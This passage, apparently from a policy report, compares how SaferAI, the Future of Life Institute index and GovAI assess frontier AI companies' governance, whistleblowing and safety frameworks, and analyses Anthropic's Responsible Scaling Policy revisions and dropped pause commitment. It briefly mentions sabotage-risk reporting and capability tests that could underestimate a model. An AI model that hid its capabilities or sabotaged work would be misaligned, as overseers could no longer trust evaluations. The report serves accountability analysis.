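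Companies' fear of being held to their promises is a better explanation for the vague wording. California's SB 53, covered in a later section, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. That gives lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may", and SaferAI gives lower scores for that change. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, but argue that this is part of the accountability frameworks are meant to provide. Their scores make vagueness a little more embarrassing, but a bad score harms a company much less than a lawsuit would.

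An outside audit could help when a company's public promises are loose, because the auditor can check what the company does. Stelling and colleagues give credit for audits on some criteria. An audit works only if the company gives the auditor enough access and the findings reach someone who can act on them.

### Other rankings and Anthropic's new policy

SaferAI's overall ranking puts Meta (21 per cent) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20 per cent). AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. AI Lab Watch covers safety research, model cards and other conduct, while SaferAI's scores depend on the framework. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release, and Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary language. Meta's one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it does more about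 safety. SaferAI's ranking is more useful for comparing what the two companies have promised, though their scores are almost level.

Comparisons over time also need care because SaferAI has changed which documents it counts since its first ratings. Meta's overall score rose from 14 per cent in 2024 to 22 per cent in July 2025, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Meta published its frontier framework between those dates, which may explain the rise, but the change in documents may also have contributed.

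The biggest gap in the scores now is that SaferAI's 49 per cent for Anthropic's governance describes a policy no longer in force. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, from May 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the early versions, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The revised SaferAI paper mentions the change but keeps the old scores, and SaferAI does not appear to have published new ones.

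Losing the pause commitment would not have changed that 49 per cent, because SaferAI counts pausing under risk analysis. The pause criterion makes up a little over 3 per cent of the overall score, and Anthropic had earned half marks on it. Removing that credit and changing nothing else would take less than two points off Anthropic's overall 34 per cent and put it about level with OpenAI. Many people regarded the commitment as the central promise of the policy, but the penalty for dropping it is small because the score is spread over 65 criteria, which limits the weight of even the most important commitment.

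The closest to current scores are from the Future of Life Institute, whose panel graded safety frameworks on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The panel considered the same four dimensions as SaferAI but gave each company one grade for all four, so governance has no separate grade, and the letters can't be converted into SaferAI's percentages. The grades also predate the latest text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July.

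## The AI Safety Index: a panel grades governance

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. Unlike SaferAI, the institute also gathers evidence of what companies do, and a panel of outside experts grades all of it. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator is a topic the institute collects facts on, such as how a company has treated whistleblowers.

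Seven reviewers, mostly professors of computer science and specialists in AI policy, received the evidence on 3 June 2026. They graded only the domains that matched their expertise, so fewer than seven people may have graded any one domain. A short scale describes each letter grade. In governance, for example, a B requires defined roles and accountability measures with only minor gaps. Like the GovAI rubric, the index sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer might grade governance mostly on a company's legal structure and another mostly on its treatment of staff. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

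Most of the evidence is public and ranges from company policies to news reports. To fill the gaps, the institute emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions (34 in the printed version). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

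### Two grades that involve governance

The Safety Frameworks domain covers a company's published framework, with risk governance as one of the four indicators behind a single grade.

The Governance and Accountability domain has four indicators that go beyond the framework, but none of them covers who can stop a release. One indicator is the company's legal structure and mandate. The other three are about whistleblowing: whether the company's policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

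| Company | Safety Frameworks | Governance and Accountability | Governance and Accountability, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C- |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded |

Only Anthropic got a better grade for governance than for its framework. The lowest grades depend partly on how lenient the reviewers were. Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all signed the same set of Chinese safety commitments, but none has published a framework, and the grading scale reserves an F for companies without a credible one. Reviewers still raised Alibaba and Z.ai to a D- because they have dedicated safety teams.

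Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must consider a public purpose alongside profit. The Future of Life Institute lists most of the others simply as for-profit companies. The reviewers need more than a label, as xAI's history shows. xAI became a benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024, but according to the institute, it was still claiming it in court a year later.

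### Scoring a whistleblowing policy

The index's whistleblowing indicators bear most directly on noncompliance, because staff are often the only people who can see that a company has skipped a test or switched off a safeguard. The institute scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Most of these come from general standards such as the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, and a few are specific to AI. The panel sees the scores before it grades.

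| Group of items | Examples | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | Anonymous two-way reporting, a separate route for complaints about executives | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection | Confidentiality, a list of banned reprisals | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation | An impartial recipient, a reply within seven days, a right of appeal | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Quality assurance | Statistics on outcomes, staff training, outside certification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
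| AI safety | Protection for reporting a breach of the safety framework | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

xAI averages 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's covers many kinds of concerns. Anthropic's, released in February 2026, specifically covers noncompliance with its safety framework. Anthropic also has a broader policy that it keeps internal. Google and Meta have internal policies, and their public codes of conduct describe some of the reporting channels. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel but publishes no details. Alibaba promises in its code of ethics not to retaliate against whistleblowers.

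All four companies in the table score 10 for protecting staff who report a breach of the safety framework. They differ more in who receives the report. Anthropic lets staff report anonymously and choose between several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Meta is still developing its procedure, under which every report will ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer, among others. The Chief AI Officer also approves deployments, so a complaint that Meta launched a model too early would reach the person who approved the launch. Meta scores zero on whether it has a separate route for complaints about executives.

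Anthropic also scores zero on that item, which seems inconsistent with the institute's own note that a board member can receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The institute states in its summary that even the leaders score at or near zero on both investigation and quality assurance, but its table supports this only for quality assurance. Investigation scores are low but range from 2 to 6, and the companies have different gaps. OpenAI gets full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and for giving feedback within three months, and no other company scores close to that on either. Only Google gets any credit for a right of appeal. Anthropic has expert investigators but no stated deadlines.

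A policy that earned full marks for deadlines would still not help much just before a launch. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield had reported the faulty filter ten days before launch. The company could have met the seven-day standard by acknowledging the report with three days left, then finished investigating long after customers had the model. The standards suit fraud or harassment, where an investigation can take weeks without defeating its purpose. A policy for frontier AI would need an urgent procedure that could delay a release, and none of the 29 items covers one.

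Quality assurance scores are so low partly because of how the institute collects and scores evidence. It gives zero whenever it finds no information. The items in this group include statistics on past reports, rules for keeping records and outside certification, which a policy written for employees would rarely mention. The survey's 16 questions on whistleblowing don't cover them either. A company with an excellent system of records could therefore score zero because it had no obvious place to describe that system. The five groups count equally towards the average, so a company that scores zero here loses two points out of ten.

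The companies could still have supplied the information. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so confidentiality is a poor excuse for publishing nothing. The zeros are a fair judgement of the companies' transparency, but weak evidence that the companies keep no records or never check whether their systems work.

Small differences between the averages mean little. Google scores 10 on each of the four AI safety items, but the institute gives the four together a 9, the same as in the winter. Correcting this apparent slip would raise Google's average to 5.8, ahead of Anthropic's.

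### What the survey added

Meta did not answer the survey for the Winter 2025 edition but did in 2026, and its whistleblowing score rose from 2.2 to 4.7. Its score for AI safety items went from 0 to 8. Some of the gain may come from the new framework it published in April 2026, which also covers whistleblowing, but much of the gain probably comes from Meta describing a policy that outsiders can't read.

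In the survey, the institute also asked each company how much of its framework it had put into practice. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, which it had revised three days before the survey went out. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented". The institute asked companies that chose this option to name the missing parts, but the published answers include none. OpenAI chose "implementation in progress", a year after publishing its framework.

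This is close to what a compliance grader would want, but it is hard to use. OpenAI may be further behind than the others, or it may have read the question more strictly. A reviewer who took the answers at face value would reward Google for its confidence and penalise OpenAI, which may only have been more candid. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

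Some answers deserve more trust because they make the company look worse, so it had little reason to invent them. OpenAI said that it has no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body when a model exceeds its own threshold for unacceptable risk. It also said that outside testers had finished their work only after broad use of the model inside the company, which nobody could have learned from its framework.

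Other answers show the limits of multiple choice. The institute asked whether companies had released the same version of their latest model that they had tested. Google DeepMind chose the option that it had changed the model and described all the changes in the model's documentation, but it added in a comment that the changes were very minor and were not in the summary model card. An auditor could have checked the changes by comparing the two versions, but the panel had only the answer and the comment.

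Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions by reporting no changes since the previous year. The institute could use Google DeepMind's detailed earlier answers, but it had no earlier answers from Z.ai, which had skipped the same questions in the winter.

Google's scores also show how much the grades depend on the scorer. Although the company reported no changes, 11 of its 29 scores changed between the two editions. Its score for protecting the people who handle reports rose from 0 to 8, while its score for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0. New public evidence may explain some of these changes, but the institute probably also interpreted the same answers differently.

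### Conduct at odds with policy

The panel also considered how companies have treated people who spoke up, and found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The strength of the evidence varies a good deal.

The case against Meta is the best documented. An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta sought the ruling under a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left, and argues that she did so voluntarily. No one disputes that the company is enforcing the agreement, and one reviewer cited this as a reason for lowering Meta's grade. Meta also scores zero on whether it exempts safety concerns from such agreements.

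An AI engineer at Google alleges that the company unfairly fired him after he protested its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. A former director at Google Cloud alleges that his supervisor blacklisted him after he reported misconduct. A senior sales employee made a similar retaliation claim, but a judge dismissed it. The institute includes all three cases in its evidence, but the dismissed claim should count for very little.

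In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, citing sexual discrimination as the reason. The sequence of events is consistent with both retaliation and the company's account, and the index contains no evidence that would decide between them. In 2021, Alibaba dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The company said she had spread false information.

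These cases give some evidence of how each company responds to embarrassment, but none involves a report that the company had broken its safety framework. A company might tolerate technical criticism from safety researchers and still treat a harassment complaint badly, or the reverse. An anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear would be better evidence. The index's guidance for reviewers describes such a survey, but the institute reports none at any of the nine companies.

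### When there is nothing to report

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no publicly reported cases of retaliation. Some reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the clean record. As the Future of Life Institute points out, the absence of incidents does not demonstrate accountability or document a failure.

A company may have no reported retaliation because people can speak freely or because they are too frightened to complain. The public record also depends on the country. Much of the evidence against Google comes from employment tribunals and lawsuits, which journalists can follow. China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, according to the institute, so an employee at DeepSeek or Z.ai has less reason to expect that a public complaint would help. A clean record there is therefore weaker evidence of a healthy culture than it would be in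 London or California.

A lack of complaints about reprisals would be easier to interpret if companies published how many concerns their staff raise. Suppose Larkfield reported that its staff had raised 30 concerns in a year, that it had acted on 12, and that nobody had complained of reprisals. That would be encouraging, because people were evidently using the system. If staff had raised no concerns at all during a year of hurried launches, the lack of complaints would be worrying. The institute gives credit for publishing such figures, but none of the nine companies has earned that credit.

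The index handles missing evidence inconsistently. A company that publishes nothing about its whistleblowing policy scores zero for quality, but a company with no known incidents gets a blank entry that each reviewer interprets freely. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all received an F for governance, so the reviewers who gave credit for a clean record had little effect on the result. An F is reasonable as a measure of what a company has shown outsiders. It would be much harder to defend as a finding that speaking up is riskier for staff at Mistral than at Meta, which has a far better policy score but won an arbitration ruling against a former employee.

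### Grades that readers cannot rebuild

A panel's main advantage over a checklist is that it can discount a good document when the company behaves badly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have whistleblowing scores within one point of each other, but their governance grades range from B to D+. Meta more than doubled its policy score between the two editions, but its grade rose only from D to D+. SaferAI's scores depend only on the text, so they cannot be adjusted for a company's behavior.

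But outsiders cannot reconstruct the grade. With SaferAI's ratings, by contrast, anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them and calculate a new score. Readers can see that Google's C- reflects its ordinary corporate structure, its lack of a full public policy and several complaints against it, but not how much each counted. The institute does not publish how many reviewers graded the domain or how far apart their grades were, so a C could mean that all of them thought a company mediocre, or that some thought it good and others bad.

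Changes over time are also hard to explain. Anthropic's higher grade fits the evidence, since the company had promised in the winter to publish its whistleblowing policy and then did so. But OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, perhaps because of the executive's dismissal, even though its policy score rose from 4.8 to 5.4.

The falls lower down are harder to explain. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai each have the same average whistleblowing score as in the Future of Life Institute's winter edition, but all four have dropped two steps in governance. xAI stopped answering the survey, which may have counted against it, but DeepSeek fell as far and had not answered in the winter either. Two of the eight winter reviewers also left the panel and one new member joined. The different mix of graders could account for part of the fall, even if the companies' conduct did not change.

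The institute wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies. The written recommendations help, such as the one for Meta to bring its culture into line with its whistleblowing policy. But a company whose grade falls can't tell whether it has become worse or was graded by a stricter panel. The institute could reduce this problem without naming reviewers by publishing the number of reviewers for each domain and the range of their grades, and by asking returning reviewers to regrade a few of the previous edition's files.

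## Anthropic's policy: responsible officer, trust and pause promise

Anthropic has the best governance marks from both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's panel. It weakened its policy in February 2026 by withdrawing its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, but has since strengthened it by giving its trust new powers over outside review. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

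### Who decides and who is told

The policy centers on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report assesses the risks of the company's models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Staff experts draft it, ask colleagues for comments and usually consult trusted outsiders. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal comments.

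The board and the trust have more say when a marginal risk argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other companies' AI already poses. In such cases, both bodies must approve the Risk Report.

| Person or body | Usual role | If marginal risk plays a major role | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
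| Chief executive | Decides, with the officer | Decides, subject to approval | Proposes policy changes with the officer |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides, with the chief executive | Decides, subject to approval | Interprets the policy, reviews major contracts |
| Board | Informed afterwards | Can block | Approves policy changes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Informed afterwards | Can block | Advises on policy changes, can require an outside review |
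| Outside reviewers | Comment, if there is a review | Comment, if there is a review | None |

The policy doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk played a "major role". A drafter could avoid two extra approvals by arguing that the model's risks are low in absolute terms, which requires approval from only the two executives.

The officer may also have blocking power, since the policy makes the decision joint and lists approving deployments among the officer's duties. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and doesn't cover who can dismiss the officer.

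Some of these steps used to be stricter. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the two executives had to share a deployment decision with the board and the trust "before moving forward". Neither body could veto the decision, but a director who disagreed would have known in time to object. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required separate internal reviewers to criticise a draft Risk Report, whereas the current version only requires internal feedback, which could come from anyone. That change probably dates from version 3.1, in April. The policy's changelog lists a revision to internal feedback, but the online log (Anthropic, 2026) lists only two other changes and some smaller edits for style and clarity.

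Risk Reports also don't coincide with launches. Suppose Anthropic published one in March and launched a much more capable model in May, with the next report planned for August. Anthropic would have to publish an analysis of the new model's risks at launch, and the officer would have to approve the deployment. But the policy sets out the full approval procedure only for Risk Reports, so it is unclear whether the board and the trust would have a veto if the May analysis relied on marginal risk.

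The policy requires less advance scrutiny of internal use. It doesn't require a review before that use begins, although Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on such a review. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses risks significantly beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must also discuss how the company decided to use the model.

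### The trust and outside reviewers

Version 3.0 required Anthropic to get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and was redacted so heavily that an outside expert could not judge its conclusions. A highly capable model was roughly one that could replace all of the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. GovAI criticised these conditions as narrow. Anthropic chose the reviewers and only consulted the trust about them.

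Version 3.2, released on 29 April 2026, partly addressed this. The trust can now require an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly on training, test results and safeguards. These changes are useful because the trust otherwise depends on what the two executives send it.

They don't amount to a power to stop a release, and the timing makes them weaker. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. A review on that schedule could therefore arrive 37 days after the board and the trust received the report, when customers might already have the model. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing outside reviews before the two bodies consider a report, but hasn't committed to this.

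The policy protects the reviewers' independence fairly well. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the company's conduct. But the policy leaves open whether the trust or the company decides if a review requested by the trust will be public. A private review could inform the trustees without putting any outside pressure on the company.

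### Reporting a breach

Under Anthropic's first published noncompliance policy, staff could report suspected breaches anonymously through an outside tool. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) noted that research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models also seemed able to use it. Their access matters because outside testers may notice a skipped step that employees have got used to.

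Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and published the new version in March. According to Anthropic's log, the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Anthropic is likely to learn more from informal questions than from formal reports, because an engineer who is unsure whether a late test breaks the rules can ask without accusing anyone.

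Under version 3.4, Anthropic must investigate reports promptly, document its findings and protect the person who reported from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and must hear promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. If a report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

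The policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares every major decision with the officer. This may be why the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no credit for a separate route for complaints about executives.

Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for a breach, which could mean anything from a reminder to dismissal. The policy doesn't mention bonuses or specify who would discipline the two executives. The revision improved the chances of detecting a breach but didn't clarify the consequences, since version 2.2 used almost the same phrase.

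The commitment to public disclosure has become weaker. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to release information periodically about internal reports of possible noncompliance. Under version 3.4, it "may" give public notice of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Risk Reports must still describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report, so some breaches would become public, though a failure to follow the approval procedure might not.

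### Four lapses from 2024

Anthropic has published one detailed account of its own noncompliance, in October 2024, when it replaced the first version of the policy. It disclosed four lapses and concluded that all posed minimal risk.

| Lapse | Response |
|---|---|
| A round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
| Staff replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which the old wording arguably required | Clarified the wording |
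| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability | Began tracking these gaps |
| Tests in one domain weren't designed to show that a model was well short of a danger threshold | Noted in the new policy that such margins are hard to predict |

The three-day delay is the least important lapse. The missing techniques are more serious because a test without them can make a model look weaker than it is, so a dangerous model might appear to fall below a threshold. These techniques included letting a model try a task several times and keeping its best answer, and prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought a large underestimate unlikely, but outsiders had no independent evidence of this.

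The disclosure shows that someone at Anthropic compared its practice with its policy and that the company was willing to publish embarrassing results. This is better evidence of monitoring than a promise to monitor. However, Anthropic itself decided what counted as a lapse, how serious it was and how to respond, and it responded to the deadline lapse by extending the interval from three months to six. Six months may well be better if three led to rushed tests. But a company that reviews itself can always conclude that the rule was at fault, and one of the two lessons Anthropic drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

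The policy requires Anthropic to commission a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were sound, and the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing it.

### What the pause commitment required

Versions 1.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. In the opening of version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

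The rules set out several steps before a pause. If a model needed the third level of safeguards (ASL-3) and Anthropic couldn't provide them at once, the chief executive and the officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures were possible, the company would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one, or delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security safeguards were in place. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely. The chief executive and the officer, who would suffer commercially from a pause, also judged whether interim measures were good enough to avoid one.

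Under a footnote in the policy, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and the second made the exception much broader. The footnote was attached to the rule on amending the policy, so using it would probably have required the board's approval.

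### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic promises to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 keeps this structure, which leaves four kinds of statement with very different force.

| Status | Examples | If Anthropic falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment whatever rivals do | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons; publish Risk Reports | It has broken its policy |
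| Commitment that depends on rivals | Delay a highly capable model in two scenarios | It has broken its policy, if it accepts that the scenario applies |
| Public goal | Ambitious security research; central records of AI development | It reports the failure and may revise the goal |
| Recommendation to the industry | Security that could withstand thieves backed by most states | It describes the gap in a Risk Report |

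The policy doesn't always clearly separate promises from aspirations. Its main table lists the security research and central records under what "we will" do once AI can automate research, but its introduction describes goals of this kind as "not hard commitments". Graders could reasonably disagree about how to classify them.

Anthropic also judges whether it has met its goals. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. Achieving a difficult goal early suggests that public goals can motivate a company, although Anthropic set the target,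 ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

Appendix A of the policy contains the commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model that capable can make such an argument, it must delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

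Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are close to building a highly capable model, and one rival has poor safeguards. Neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. Competitive pressure is strongest in this situation, which also seems more likely than either of the others. Anthropic would still need the approval of its board and trust if it relied heavily on the rival's conduct to justify going ahead. In version 3.1, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves the decision entirely to the company.

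Uncertainty also favours going ahead, because Anthropic has a duty to delay only when it has strong or clear evidence about its rivals. The company admits that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

### The collective action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, and a pause by one careful company could increase that risk. If others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace of development, while the careful company falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

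This argument holds only if a pause raises the risk from rivals by more than it cuts the pausing company's own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Larkfield's models add 1 point of catastrophic risk a year and a careless rival's add 4. If Larkfield pauses and the rival carries on as before, the total falls from 5 to 4. The pause backfires only if it raises the risk from the rival by more than 1 point, perhaps because the rival no longer benefits from Larkfield's research or feels less pressure to match its safeguards. If the pause alarmed governments into acting, the risk from the rival might fall instead. Anthropic's policy gives no estimate of these indirect effects.

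Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons when it announced version 3.0. Its models were passing most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest of its five security levels "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

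Another reason was that a heavy penalty for crossing a threshold discourages a company from admitting that it has crossed one. This had begun to matter under the old policy. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold, along with the duty to make a case that risks beyond it were acceptable. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised to do for models of that strength, though the timing of the change may look suspicious.

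Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer has to pause if it reports high risk, but it may need the approval of its board and trust, so the two executives still have some incentive to describe the risk as low.

### Was it ever binding?

Critics of the change argue that the old promise gave Anthropic only a reputation for caution and never bound the company, which could rewrite it at any time. The two executives could propose an amendment and the board could approve it after consulting the trust, without any outsider's consent. The leadership would pause even without a promise if it still favoured pausing, and could change the policy if it didn't.

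This goes a little too far, because withdrawing a public promise has consequences that can influence a decision even when they don't determine it. Anthropic had to publish its reasons and face months of criticism, and defenders of the change point out that the rewrite took about a year of work. Anthropic also credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous content. The promise was probably most effective when keeping it was difficult but manageable, and its critics are right that this isn't the situation people want a pause commitment for.

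They also have a good case that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund found that many people had understood it as binding and that the company had failed to correct them. The competitor clause is a limited defence, since it was in a footnote and covered only a rival that had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February rather than invoking the clause, and by its own account the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen.

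Williams and Freund initially disliked the new version, mainly because dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies a launch would attract much less attention. Defenders of the change doubt that a lone pause would work as a warning, because the company might look alarmist while its rivals recruited its staff and investors. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adopting anything like Risk Reports.

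Their view became more favourable after closer study. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they largely accepted the collective action argument. They considered three options: keeping the promise and honouring it, keeping it and using the competitor clause, or dropping it and explaining why. They preferred the last because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially for internal models, and noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in place.

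Anthropic had more than those three options. As GovAI itself pointed out, the company could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any deployment above a certain level of capability. Neither would have forced it to fall behind its rivals. The collective action argument can justify dropping a promise to pause unilaterally, but it does little to explain why two executives should continue to make most decisions without the board's approval.

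### The two versions compared

| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same |
| Who else can block a release? | Nobody; board and trust informed before deployment | Board or trust if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise informed after approval |
| What happens after a breach? | Anonymous reports to the officer; periodic public information; unspecified corrective action | Choice of recipients; quarterly reports to the board; optional public notice; unspecified corrective action |
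| Do commitments hold under competition? | Pause if safeguards are missing, with an exception in a footnote | Delay in two scenarios; otherwise the company decides |

Version 3.4 is clearly weaker than version 2.2 on competition, but it gives the trust somewhat more power to block decisions. Under version 2.2, the company only had to consult the trust before lowering its safeguards because of a rival. Now the trust can veto a decision that relies heavily on what rivals are doing, although the company may be able to avoid the veto by justifying the decision differently.

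Version 3.4 also omits some smaller commitments that would have made a pause more credible. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to prepare procedures for pausing training and to run exercises to test its readiness. It also promised to publish amendments before they took effect, but it may now publish them the day they take effect. An employee or regulator who objects to a change may therefore not learn of it until it is in force.

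Neither version gives an outsider any way to enforce it. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and keeps its legal duties in separate compliance documents.

### Grading a promise that may not last

A grader who looks only at how strict the text is would prefer version 2.2, while one who cares only about whether the company will keep its promises might prefer version 3.4. A firm promise can deserve more credit than a modest one even if the company will probably break it. Suppose a grader thinks a company has a 10% chance of honouring a promise to pause and a 90% chance of honouring a promise to publish a candid report. If a pause would prevent 20 times as much harm as a report, the promise to pause still has more than twice the expected benefit (0.1 × 20 = 2, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9).

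Credit for a pause promise should depend on how easily the company can withdraw it. A grader could have assessed this in 2025, because the competitor clause and the amendment rule were both in the published text. SaferAI's half marks for the old pause commitment look about right in hindsight. A promise that the company could weaken only after six months' notice, or only with the trust's consent, would have deserved higher marks.

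Candour about withdrawing a commitment should count towards transparency, but it shouldn't make up for the loss of that commitment. Otherwise a company could earn credit for a bold promise, withdraw it before it became hard to keep, and then earn credit again for admitting that it was unrealistic. Graders should also trust the company's next promise a little less. Anthropic was more open than it needed to be, but a fair grader would still lower its mark for commitments under competition.

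In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This complicates any such grade, because the company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier.

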